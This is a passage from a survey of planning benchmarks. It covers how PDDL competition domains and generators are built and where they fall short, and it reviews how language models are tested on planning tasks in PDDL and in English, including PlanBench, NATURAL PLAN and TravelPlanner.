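Zheng and colleagues wrote that experts have to handcraft "the domains and problems". Domains and problems involve very different amounts of handwork. People wrote the five actions of Airport, but the Astras simulator generated its 50 problems. Sebastian Trüg, a member of the team, extended Astras to save the traffic at any moment as a PDDL problem, and ran it on five airports that ranged from the smallest possible layout to all of Munich. The largest problem has 15 airplanes to move and, in some versions, 10 more about to land. The simulator also included Frankfurt and Zurich, but they proved too large.

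Most domains have an *instance generator*, a program that takes a few parameters and a random seed and writes a new problem. *Automatic Configuration of Benchmark Sets for Classical Planning*, by Torralba, Seipp and Sievers, gives the example of Nomystery, a domain in which a truck with limited fuel delivers packages. Its generator lets the user set the number of locations, packages and roads, and the most fuel a road can require. Another parameter, C, sets the truck's fuel to C times the minimum needed to solve the task. The truck has no fuel to spare at C = 1, and more as C increases.

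Writing a generator also takes some expertise. If one for the trip domain drew cities, stays and flights at random, it might leave out a flight that every itinerary needs. To guarantee a solution, its author could program it to choose a route first, list the flights along it and then add others. Once the generator is written, the thousandth trip takes no more effort than the second, so the objection about handcrafting is sound for domains but mostly mistaken for problems.

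### Faults in the accumulated collection

Researchers usually test new planners on problems from past competitions, because a shared set makes results comparable. Torralba and colleagues examined the classical planning problems collected from the competitions between 1998 and 2018. They found duplicate problems, problems without a solution, domains with modelling errors and domains that had become trivial. The number of problems per domain also varied widely. For satisficing planning, Grid had 5 and Openstacks had 160, so Openstacks counted far more towards a total score.

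They considered the narrow range of difficulty the most important fault. Organisers had adjusted each problem set to the planners of its year, and planners then improved. When Torralba and colleagues ran eight satisficing planners from 2018, every one of them solved all 150 problems in Miconic, the elevator domain, and all 35 in Blocksworld. Some early problems, on the other hand, were still too hard for planners that guarantee a cheapest plan. The following coverage figures for three planners show what difference the choice of problems can make:

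| | LAMA | Decstar | OLCFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomystery, 20 competition problems | 11 | 20 | 12 |
| Rovers, 40 competition problems | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Woodworking, 50 competition problems | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | 101 | 110 | 102 |
| Nomystery, 30 new problems | 25 | 30 | 24 |
| Rovers, 30 new problems | 22 | 18 | 21 |
| Woodworking, 30 new problems | 18 | 27 | 30 |
| **Total** | 65 | 75 | 75 |

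Decstar looks clearly best on the competition problems, but only because two of the three domains were too easy to reveal differences between the planners. Each planner leads in one domain on the new problems.

### Scaling difficulty automatically

Torralba and colleagues produced the new problems with a program that chooses the parameters of existing generators. They wanted each domain to have some problems that every planner solves and some that no current planner solves, with difficulty rising smoothly in between.

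Smoothness matters because coverage only counts the problems a planner solves within the time limit. Suppose planner B is always twice as fast as planner A, each problem takes three times as long as the one before, and the limit is 300 seconds. If A solves its last problem in 250 seconds, it would need 750 for the next one and B would need 375. Both fail, so they have the same coverage even though B is faster. In general, if B is K times as fast and each problem takes C times as long as the one before, B is certain to solve more problems only if K is at least C. Torralba and colleagues therefore aimed for a C of about 1.5 to 2. In the existing problems for Barman, a domain from the 2011 competition, runtimes jumped about tenfold after every four problems.

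The program builds sequences of problems in which chosen parameters grow at a steady rate. For example, a delivery domain might start with two packages and one truck, then add one package at each step and one truck at every second step. An automatic configuration tool tries many starting values and rates. For each candidate sequence, it runs a simple baseline planner and a few of the best planners for that domain, with a limit of three minutes per problem. It penalises sequences whose runtimes grow too slowly or too fast. An optimisation program then combines parts of the best sequences into a set of exactly 30 problems, including at least one that the baseline solves within 30 seconds. The final problems use new random seeds so that the set is not tailored to the problems the planners ran on.

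To test the method, the researchers configured one set using only planners from 2014 or earlier and then ran planners from 2018 on it. In 21 of 26 domains, the new set showed more differences in coverage among satisficing planners than the competition problems did, and in 4 it showed fewer. In Blocksworld, 27 of the 28 pairs of planners differed in coverage on the new problems, compared with none on the old ones. The gain was smaller for optimal planners, since their problems tend to get harder very quickly with size anyway. The method failed to make Miconic and Elevators hard for satisficing planners, which all solved all 30 new problems.

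A person still has to write the domain and the generator, and specify which parameters may grow and within what limits. Torralba and colleagues point out that a good benchmark should contain problems that are interesting in practice, which they consider subjective and not something their tool can determine.

### How the selection changes the ranking

The choice of domains can affect a ranking as much as the choice of problems. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) ran 13 versions of seven planners on a large collection of problems, including those from the first two competitions, and allowed half an hour for each attempt. Howe had served on the committee that designed PDDL.

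Howe and Dahlman asked developers which domains they had used while writing their planners. Of the nine planner versions they could check this way, eight did significantly better on those domains than on the rest. One planner solved 52 of its 61 development problems and 234 of 889 others, not counting those on which it ran out of time. This may be because developers tailor their programs to familiar domains, even unintentionally, or because they chose easier domains to work with. Howe and Dahlman also suspected that the lists they received were incomplete.

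In their next experiment, they drew five domains at random, ranked the 13 planner versions by the number of problems solved, and repeated this ten times. The same version ranked higher in all ten draws for only 21 of the 78 pairs of versions. With thirty domains per draw, about half of those available, the number rose to 44. Two careful researchers who each test on a few domains can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of two planners is better.

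Howe and Dahlman also shuffled the order of actions and preconditions, eighteen years before Vallati and colleagues did so on a larger scale. They made ten shuffled versions of each of 410 problems from the 2000 competition. The order determined whether a planner found a solution on 14 of the problems for the least sensitive planner and on 167 for the most sensitive ones.

Some domains carried wrong labels for the language features they require. One planner that could not handle conditional effects appeared to solve 138 problems containing them, but those problems were labeled as needing ADL and used only STRIPS. Other planners relied on such labels and rejected problems they might have solved. Howe and Dahlman recommended that authors verify the labels, that researchers include shuffled versions in their tests, and that the community discard easy problems and add realistic ones. They suggested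 that researchers who want to show general performance draw domains at random. They also advised researchers to state in advance what they expect a planner to be good at and to choose problems that test this.

### Where the 2023 and 2026 domains came from

Two decades later, organisers still relied on volunteers for new domains. The International Planning Competition's *Call for Domains* for 2023 asked only for an informal email at first, and the organisers offered to help adapt each proposal. They judged submissions mainly by whether the domain modelled a real application, came with a generator for problems of controllable difficulty, was hard for some reason other than size, and had a way to find optimal solutions. They knew that entrants who submitted a domain would have some advantage on it, and accepted this as an incentive to send good ones.

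The classical tracks used seven new domains, and researchers have since tested language models on some of them. According to the organisers' slides, Fišer and Pommerening (2023), *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, four of the domains came from submissions. The organisers adapted the other three from competitions in Answer Set Programming, a logic-based way of stating search problems.

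| Domain | Task | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Folding | Fold a string of elements that stands for a protein | Answer Set Programming competition |
| Labyrinth | Leave a maze that changes along the way | Submitted |
| Quantum Circuit Layout Synthesis | Map a quantum program onto actual hardware | Submitted |
| Recharging Robots | Guard areas with robots that share battery charge | Submitted |
| Ricochet Robots | Reach a target with robots that stop only at obstacles | Answer Set Programming competition |
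| Rubik's Cube | Solve the cube | Submitted |
| Slitherlink | Solve a logic puzzle | Answer Set Programming competition |

Four of the seven domains are puzzles or based on board games, including the Rubik's Cube, which Hoffmann and colleagues cited in 2006 as an example of a diverse but unrealistic domain. The quantum domain won the best submission award. It is the only one without a generator, because its problems come from the standard benchmark set of quantum layout research.

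The submitters' advantage did not always show. Daniel Gnad and Álvaro Torralba submitted the Recharging Robots domain and helped write DecStar-2023, which won the agile track but came fifth on that domain.

The organisers also wanted to make encoding easier. As Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, the new domains make full use of "or", quantifiers and conditional effects, in the hope that developers would add support for these features to their planners. In the meantime, the organisers supplied a tool that compiles the features away, ran every planner on both versions and counted the better result for each domain. This moves some of the work from people who write domains to people who develop planners, who have to do it only once for each planner.

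In the optimal track, 11 of the 22 entrants still supported conditional effects poorly or not at all. The Rubik's Cube domain depends on these effects so heavily that compiling them away would make the problems too large to be usable. One entrant, CEGAR++, solved none of the Rubik's Cube problems and finished fifth overall. It solved 65 problems in the other six domains, more than any entrant except the winner, Ragnarok, so it would have placed second without the Rubik's Cube domain. Taitler and colleagues warn that no year's domains represent all possible tasks and that the scores are necessarily biased. They tried to direct this bias towards practically interesting domains.

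For the 2026 numeric tracks, the International Planning Competition's *Preliminary Schedule and Call for Domains* repeated the 2023 terms almost word for word. Anyone could propose a domain until 31 March, and the organisers would check whether it was suitable and how easily its difficulty could be scaled.

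## Giving formal planning problems to language models, in English or in PDDL

Problems from past planning competitions are convenient for testing whether language models can plan, because a validator can check every answer. But the problems are written in PDDL, and many researchers began by translating them into English. The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 can work directly from the PDDL.

### From PDDL to English and back

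*Template translation* turns each formal fact or action into a fixed English sentence with slots for names. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, used it to build a benchmark from two competition domains: Blocksworld, and Logistics, in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages. In their version of Blocksworld, moving a block takes two actions, since a hand first lifts the block and then sets it down. One of their tasks has a red block on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. The translation goes fact by fact:

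| PDDL | English |
|---|---|
| `(clear red)` | the red block is clear |
| `(clear yellow)` | the yellow block is clear |
| `(handempty)` | the hand is empty |
| `(on red blue)` | the red block is on top of the blue block |
| `(on yellow orange)` | the yellow block is on top of the orange block |
| `(ontable blue)` | the blue block is on the table |
| `(ontable orange)` | the orange block is on the table |
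| Goal: `(on orange red)` | the orange block is on top of the red block |

The prompt begins with the rules of the domain in English, for example that the hand can hold only one block. It then gives a solved example, followed by the new task. The model has to answer in English, with one action per line.

GPT-4 gave a six-step plan for this task. The plan was to take the yellow block off the orange one and put it down, take the red block off the blue one and put it down, then pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. A program matched each line to an action template, turning "unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block" into `(unstack yellow orange)`. The validator VAL then carried out the six actions from the initial state and accepted the plan.

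The plan stored with the task has only four steps, because the red block can stay where it is. A program that compared GPT-4's answer with the stored plan would have marked the answer wrong. PlanBench has a separate test for the fastest plans, in which every Blocksworld action takes one minute. GPT-4 gave the same six steps there, and that answer fails because the goal can be reached in four minutes.

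### What the translation saves

Neither the model nor a person reading the task or the answer needs PDDL for any of this, but the benchmark's author still does. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, each new domain requires a PDDL domain, a program that generates problems, and a translator with a template for every predicate and action. An expert therefore has to do everything a competition domain requires and also write the English templates.

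The trip domain from the second section would need ten templates. Its 21 `span` facts would become 21 sentences such as "A stay in Barcelona may run from day 5 to day 9." A model reading them doesn't have to work out that a flight day counts for both cities, because the encoder has already decided that. Translated English keeps the encoder's decisions, so it tests whether a model can plan under explicit rules but hardly tests whether it can infer those rules from an ordinary request.

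In 2023, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 206 of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld tasks, while the older InstructGPT-3 found one for 41. The benchmark also includes six related kinds of question, such as whether a given plan works. In one of them, the prompt shows a task with its solution and then repeats the task with the parts of the goal in a different order. The same solution still works, but GPT-4 failed on 139 of 600 such tasks.

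### Language models as translators

Writing the English version of a PDDL problem is the easiest part to automate. In *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023) used a language model to do this, with GPT-4o in later experiments. Two of the researchers had prepared planning competition domains, Jörg Hoffmann for 2004 and Daniel Fišer for 2023.

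GPT-4o first turns each predicate into a short phrase, using the same seven examples for every domain. For example, `(at ?obj ?loc)` becomes "{?obj} is at {?loc}". An ordinary program joins these phrases into a description of each action's preconditions and effects, and GPT-4o uses that description to write a phrase for the action. The program checks that every variable appears in the result and has GPT-4o revise it once if any is missing. It then assembles the complete text by fixed rules, which preserves the logical structure of the PDDL.

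Results with the automatic text were close to those with handwritten English. On 60 tasks from Blocksworld, Logistics and Depot, GPT-4o solved 18 with the automatic text and 21 with PlanBench's text when it had to give the whole plan at once. With the most successful method, in which the model reasons in writing and chooses one action at a time, it solved 50 with the automatic text and 45 with PlanBench's. However, the translator could not handle conditional effects or quantifiers, which the organisers of the 2023 competition deliberately used in their new domains. Stein and colleagues also could not run their method on seven competition domains, including Folding and Ricochet Robots, in some cases because actions had too many parameters.

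Other benchmarks still relied on people to write at least part of the text. Five researchers wrote the templates for *ACPBench* (2024), a set of questions about actions and their effects. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), researchers wrote all 23 domain descriptions and two or three sample problems per domain by hand for NL-pddlgym, a benchmark for models that write PDDL. A language model wrote the remaining problem descriptions.

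### Errors that the validator cannot find

A validator checks the PDDL, so it does not detect when the English means something else. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, print their full list of templates, and one appears to have its arguments reversed. In their grid domain, a robot collects keys to open locked cells, and `(pickup p0 key0)` means picking up the key `key0` at the place `p0`. The template for this action is "Pickup param2 at param3". Since param2 is the first argument, the English becomes "Pickup p0 at key0". A model that copies this wording from the examples in the prompt still gets full marks, because the program turns the sentence back into the correct action. The check by Stein and colleagues would also miss the error, since both variables are present.

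PlanBench has a similar error in a Logistics prompt that asks for plans with the least total time. The rules set five minutes for a flight and one minute each for loading and unloading. The solved example has two flights, one loading and one unloading, which take twelve minutes in total, but the prompt gives the total as four, the number of actions. Valmeekam and colleagues reported scores only for Blocksworld, so the error did not affect those scores.

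Descriptions written by hand can also include information that is not explicit in the formal task. In PlanBench's description of Logistics, trucks can drive directly between any two locations in a city, which Stein and colleagues point out is not explicit in the PDDL. Someone who understands both the domain and the English has to compare them, much as an expert compares a domain with the activity it describes.

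### Harder tasks from old domains

Once a formal domain exists, a program can make its tasks harder as well as more numerous. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions on the whole course of a plan, such as that a certain door must stay locked throughout. PDDL 3.0, a later version of the language, can express such conditions.

Their program first finds a shortest plan for an ordinary task, then looks for conditions that would lengthen the plan but leave the task solvable. In one example, an agent reaches a red ball in four actions by going through a green door. When the program requires the green door to stay locked and a purple box to be in another room at some point, the shortest plan has 14 actions. No existing planner could handle these conditions together with the conditional effects in some of the domains. The program therefore compiles the conditions away,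 much as the organisers in 2004 compiled away features that planners didn't support.

The English follows the structure of the formulas. The goal of reaching a red ball is written as "There is a ball v such that" followed by two conditions. This wording is precise, but it isn't how a person would ask for a ball.

OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of the Blocksworld tasks with one condition, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, and OpenAI released o3 in 2025, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current models. When a model's action does not match the required format, LexiCon's verifier replaces it with the domain's most similarly spelled action. This keeps typing errors from counting against a model, but it could also give the model credit for an action it did not choose.

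Mantenoglou and colleagues present the benchmark as future-proof because users can keep adding conditions. They argue that writing such conditions formally requires significant expertise, and their program does this for the user. To add a new domain, a user still has to supply the PDDL file, a generator for starting states and goals, a description of the environment and its actions, and a sentence for each predicate.

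### The same tasks in both forms

If language models understood English much better than PDDL, the translation would be worth the trouble even though it saves the expert no work. Stein and colleagues compared the two forms on 260 small tasks from 13 domains. They also tried purely mechanical templates, which turn a predicate `p` with two arguments into "x and y are in relation 'p'". GPT-4o solved the following numbers of tasks, averaged over five runs:

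| Form of the task | Whole plan at once | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|
| English written by GPT-4o | 100 | 174 |
| PDDL | 106 | 156 |
| Mechanical templates | 75 | 152 |

The model did better with English when it chose one action at a time and with PDDL when it wrote the whole plan. Using English or PDDL mattered less than whether the model planned step by step. In the step-by-step version, a simulator checks each action and reports any missing precondition, so the model can try another action. Letting GPT-4o also write out its reasoning raised the English scores to 125 and 194. The researchers did not try this with PDDL because they saw no comparable way to write the example reasoning. A classical planner solved all 260 tasks, in a tenth of a second on average.

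Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made the same comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of them, Azade Nova, also worked on NATURAL PLAN. On Logistics tasks, with a single solved example in the prompt, the model scored 43% in PDDL and 48% in English. On PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks, PDDL came out ahead:

| One solved example | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, English | 49.0% | 32.4% | 23.2% |
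| Gemini 1.5 Pro, English | 30.0% | 18.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PDDL | 60.0% | 36.4% | 23.6% |

Part of this gap came from the prompt's wording. PlanBench's prompts end with "My plan is as follows", and Gemini did better when the researchers asked for the plan as unformatted text. With the researchers' own Blocksworld tasks and prompts, Gemini scored 38.5% in English and 44.6% in PDDL with four blocks, and about 32% in both with five. Neither form had a consistent advantage in 2024, and rephrasing a prompt could affect scores as much as switching between English and PDDL.

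### Language models and planners on the same PDDL

By then, language models were still far behind planners, whether the problems were in English or in PDDL. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that this has changed. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 competition, 360 in total, so that no model could have seen the tasks in training.

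The models received the PDDL files directly. The prompt also contained a solved example from each of two other domains and a short checklist, which included the requirement that every action be applicable when its turn comes. The models could not call a planner, run a program or use any other tool. Each had one attempt per task, and a plan of any length counted if VAL accepted it. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

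These tasks are much larger than those in earlier tests of language models. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed a thousand steps.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing track in 2023, solved 234, and DecStar, which won the agile track, solved 227. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. One of GPT-5's plans, for an elevator in the Miconic domain, had 1,729 steps.

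The table gives the results for the best planner and the two strongest model families. The obfuscated versions replace all names with random strings.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
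| Miconic (elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 53. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini 156. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. A different choice of domains could therefore have put Scorpion Maidu ahead of Gemini, as Howe and Dahlman's experiments suggest. But the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 would appear in any selection from these eight domains, because GPT-3.5 solved no tasks in any of them.

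The models needed far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy. For a company that plans thousands of deliveries a day and already has a PDDL domain, the planner remains the sensible choice. The experiment also did not cover finding optimal plans, where the researchers still see a decisive advantage for planners.

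### Tasks with disguised names

A model may do well on the Blocksworld domain because its training data includes a lot of text about stacking blocks. *Obfuscation* tests for this by replacing meaningful names with random strings or misleading words. In PlanBench's misleading version, blocks become "objects", "object a is on object b" becomes "object a craves object b", and one action is called "feast". The rules stay the same, so the change doesn't affect a planner.

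Early language models did much worse when the names in a planning problem were changed. In PlanBench, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 tasks with the original names, 26 when they were replaced with misleading words, and 12 when they were replaced with random strings. When Stein and colleagues replaced the names in Blocksworld with "predicate1", "action1" and so on, GPT-4o solved no problems, whether it wrote the whole plan at once or chose one action at a time.

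Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names. They gave 40 Blocksworld tasks in PDDL to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model. It solved 27 with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. With names replaced, more of the model's actions were malformed or impossible, but it never refused to answer.

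Newer models depend less on the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the original names and 231 with disguised ones, which was within three of the planner Scorpion Maidu's total. With disguised names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths fewer. Gemini also wrote considerably longer reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text).

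Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that, despite the disguise, it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It recognised Sokoban, for instance, from a grid with objects that an agent can only push. Memory of similar tasks may therefore have helped in half of the domains, but it cannot explain most of the result. With the disguise, Gemini's score fell by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not.

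The drop after obfuscation is also an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on meaning. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) notes that renaming also changes how the input is split into tokens, which alone may affect performance. Random strings usually take more tokens than common words, so they make a task longer as well as less familiar.

Obfuscation is only possible because the rules are complete without the names. The NATURAL PLAN trip to Florence would lose some of its conditions if someone replaced "fly" and "visit" with random strings. The reader has to know already that a traveller is in one city at a time and that a flight connects two cities, and the prompt does not state the rule about flight days.

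### What remains of the case for English

Strong models can work from PDDL, so researchers no longer have to translate a problem into English to test them on it. They can use the existing competition domains, with their validators and generators, and generate larger tasks as models improve. This answers the part of Zheng and colleagues' objection that concerns notation, at least for the models being tested, but not the part about experts, because somebody had to write the eight domains that Corrêa and colleagues used.

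Researchers may still want English prompts for other reasons, such as studying assistants that people will address in English. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) presents 50 tasks in English and keeps the underlying PDDL model hidden. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions from the PDDL files, and people checked them against those files. The descriptions keep the exact names of objects and actions so that a program can read the answers.

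The hidden model shows which action in a plan is the first to go wrong. It also shows that ten of the tasks have no solution, which would be hard to guarantee if the tasks existed only in English. The systems recognised these tasks as unsolvable in fewer than one attempt in ten. On the solvable tasks, the best combination of language model and prompting method found valid plans for 78%.

In a second version, the system carries out its actions one at a time and can look up the current state at any point, but a single impossible action ends the attempt. This version is in principle no harder, because a system could still plan all its actions in advance. But the best score fell to 40%, and most failed attempts ended with an impossible action. Acting step by step had helped GPT-4o in the experiments by Stein and colleagues, but there the model could recover from such mistakes. The four models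 included older, cheaper ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the scores don't show what the strongest models can do.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark trades realism for rules that make every action checkable. A translated benchmark can only be as realistic as the domain it was translated from. A researcher who wants to test how well a model plans holidays or meetings, but finds no suitable domain, must either get an expert to write one or write the tasks directly in English without a formal model. The remaining case for natural-language benchmarks is therefore that they can be more realistic and don't need an expert to write a new domain.

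## Benchmarks written in ordinary language from the start

Zheng and colleagues generated the tasks in NATURAL PLAN by making random choices, adding some real data and writing the result in English. They published no PDDL with the benchmark. It has 1,600 problems about planning a trip, 1,000 about meeting friends over a day and 1,000 about scheduling on a calendar. Each problem comes with a reference plan to compare the model's plan against.

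### How NATURAL PLAN generates its tasks

For each trip, Zheng and colleagues randomly drew three to ten cities from the 48 most visited in Europe, a total length, and a number of days for each city. They then added commitments on particular dates, such as attending a conference or meeting a friend, and required every flight to be direct. They looked up the connections in Google Flights and listed them in the prompt.

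In the trip to Helsinki, Barcelona and Florence, the direct flights and the friend's dates allow only one of the six possible orders. A trip to ten cities has 3,628,800 possible orders.

The meeting tasks take place in San Francisco. Here the random choices are the friends' names, where in the city each one will be, and during which hours. Google Maps supplies the driving times. The visitor arrives somewhere at 9:00 and wants to meet as many friends as possible, each for a minimum time. In one example:

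- John is at Nob Hill until 11:00, and the visitor wants 75 minutes with him.
- Joseph is at Alamo Square from 16:15 to 18:30, for at least 105 minutes.
- Andrew is at Haight-Ashbury from 16:30 to 18:15, for at least 30 minutes.

The visitor cannot meet both Joseph and Andrew. Meeting Joseph first takes until 18:00, only fifteen minutes before Andrew leaves, which is too little time to meet him. Meeting Andrew first takes until 17:00, and the 90 minutes at most that remain with Joseph are also too short. The visitor can therefore meet at most two friends, and the reference plan does this by meeting John and then Joseph.

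In the calendar tasks, colleagues need to meet for half an hour or an hour. Half of the design varies the number of people from two to seven and fixes the day, while the other half has two people and one to five possible days. Zheng and colleagues filled each calendar with random half-hour appointments up to a set number of hours, chosen so that half of the people are busy for more than half of the working day. By this account, the appointments don't come from anyone's calendar, although the abstract names Google Calendar alongside Flights and Maps.

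### Getting down to one answer

Scoring depends on a single reference plan, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer if a task had several. For trips, Zheng and colleagues say they added enough constraints to leave only one solution. For calendars, they either ask for the earliest possible time or rule out part of the day. In one calendar task, Gerald and Melissa are both free for half an hour at 9:30, 11:00, 11:30, 16:00 and 16:30. The prompt includes a request to meet as early as possible, so only 9:30 is correct.

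Another printed example has no such sentence. Harold is free all day and Patrick has gaps at 9:30, 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30. The prompt requires only a time that works, and the reference plan gives 9:30, although noon also meets every condition. The San Francisco example has the same weakness, since meeting John and Andrew is another way to meet two friends. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), which reuses all 1,000 calendar tasks, adds a sentence to the prompt: "Several times may satisfy all constraints; give one."

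### Tool results in the prompt

A person planning these trips would have to look up the flights first, but Zheng and colleagues put the search results in the prompt to test planning separately from tool use. This also makes the benchmark much easier to run. Nobody has to maintain a simulated flight search, every model gets the same connections, and a failed query can't cause a bad itinerary. The drawback is that the model never has to decide what it needs to know, since it can infer from the flights listed in the prompt that flights matter and hotel prices don't.

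### The results in 2024

Each model saw five solved examples before the task. The scores describe models from the spring of 2024 and earlier:

| | Trips | Meetings | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4 | 31.1% | **47.0%** | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | **34.8%** | 39.1% | **48.9%** |

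Larger tasks were much harder. All five models scored below 5% on trips to ten cities and below 10% on planning a day to meet more than eight friends, though calendar scores fell less steeply as people or days were added. GPT-4o scored low on trips because it ignored conditions. Of ten sampled failures, seven included a flight that was not on the list and three broke a condition on dates.

Zheng and colleagues also asked the models to look for and correct errors in a proposed trip. This lowered every model's score, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost more than GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that the stronger models were overconfident. Their printed examples suggest that the models may also not have known that a flight day counts for both cities. GPT-4 rejected a plan with five days in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence because the stays added up to more than fourteen days. Gemini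 1.5 Pro objected that day 5 was used both for visiting Helsinki and for flying to Barcelona. Both objections are reasonable without the flight-day rule, which the self-correction prompt neither stated nor illustrated with solved examples.

Other researchers have since written such rules down. *RunAgent* (2026), which describes a system for carrying out plans stated in ordinary language, lists facts for NATURAL PLAN. The list includes the rule about flight days, and also that a person whose appointment ends at noon is free at noon, that nobody needs a break between meetings, and that a solution always exists. Someone encoding the tasks in PDDL would have had to settle most of these points first.

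Another experiment put up to 800 solved tasks in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on trips rose from 2.7% with one example to 39.9% with 800, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with 20 and got worse with more. Zheng and colleagues credit Gemini 1.5 Pro's ability to use very long prompts, here up to 355,000 tokens. But the model had already reached 34.8% on the full set with five examples, so most of the rise probably came from the first few, which would be enough to show the answer format and the rule about flight days.

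### TravelPlanner, where the agent looks things up

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which came out four months before NATURAL PLAN, took the opposite approach to tools. It tests agents, which are language models that can call other programs and act on the results. The agent receives a request for a trip of three, five or seven days in the United States and has six search tools, for cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. The tools draw on a fixed database of nearly four million entries, almost all of them flights.

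TravelPlanner contains 1,225 travel requests, 1,000 of which form the test set. To create each request, a program randomly picks a departure city, a destination and dates. Three-day trips cover one city, five-day trips cover two, and seven-day trips cover three. Easy requests are for one traveller with a budget. Medium requests are for two to eight travellers and add one more requirement, while hard requests have three requirements in all. GPT-4 then writes these details as a request in English.

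A plan has to satisfy two sets of rules. The five *hard constraints* apply when the request mentions them: the budget, house rules such as allowing pets, the type of room, the cuisine, and means of transport to avoid. The eight *common-sense constraints* always apply, although the request does not mention them:

- Everything in the plan exists in the database.
- No key information is missing, such as a place to sleep.
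- Each day's activities are in that day's city.
- The route between cities is reasonable.
- No restaurant appears twice.
- No attraction appears twice.
- The means of transport are compatible, so nobody flies out and drives their own car back.
- Each stay is at least as long as the accommodation requires.

Xie and colleagues report the share of individual checks that succeed, the share of plans that pass every check in a set, and the share that pass every check in all sets, called the *final pass rate*. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in 2024, had a final pass rate of 0.6%. In a simpler version, where the prompt names the destination cities and supplies the necessary data, its rate was 4.4%.

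In that simpler version, GPT-4-Turbo passed 80.6% of the common-sense checks, but only 15.2% of its plans passed all eight. If the checks were independent and each had an 80.6% chance of success, a plan would pass all eight about 18% of the time, so most of the drop comes from requiring a plan to pass every check. The route was almost never a problem. GPT-4-Turbo had the most trouble with the minimum stay and the budget, meeting each in only a quarter to three eighths of its plans. Both depend on the whole trip, so an agent that chooses one item at a time can easily break them.

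When GPT-4-Turbo had to find the data itself, about two thirds of its plans included something not in the database. NATURAL PLAN is designed to exclude the kind of failure that accounts for the difference between the two versions.

### Current scores on TravelPlanner

Recent scores range from under 15% to nearly 100%, depending on the method used with the model. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) reports 99.9% on the test set with Gemini 1.5 models and a method called Mind Evolution, which generates many candidate plans and repeatedly refines them. The method has to evaluate its candidates, so a benchmark's checking rules can help find a plan as well as score it.

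Agents that work through the tools in one pass do much worse. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that even leading models such as Kimi-K2.5 score below 15%. In *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 15.3% when it simply alternated between reasoning and tool calls, and 51.5% with a method called MemP.

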